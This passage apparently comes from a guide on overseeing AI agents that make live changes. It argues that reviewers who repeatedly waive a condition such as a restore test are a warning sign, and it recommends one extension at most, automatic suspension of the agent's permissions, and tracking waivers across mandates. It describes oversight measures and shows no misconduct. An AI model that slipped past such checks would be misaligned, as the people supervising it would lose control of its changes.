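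The last sign is that reviewers keep waiving the same condition. The engineer might be too busy for the restore test in March, and again in April, while the agent continues to make live changes. The firm should allow one extension at most, with a date on which software suspends the agent's permissions if the test hasn't happened. It should also count the waivers for each condition across all its mandates. If reviewers waive a condition nearly every time, the firm should remove it from future mandates or, if it's still needed, find someone with the time to check it.
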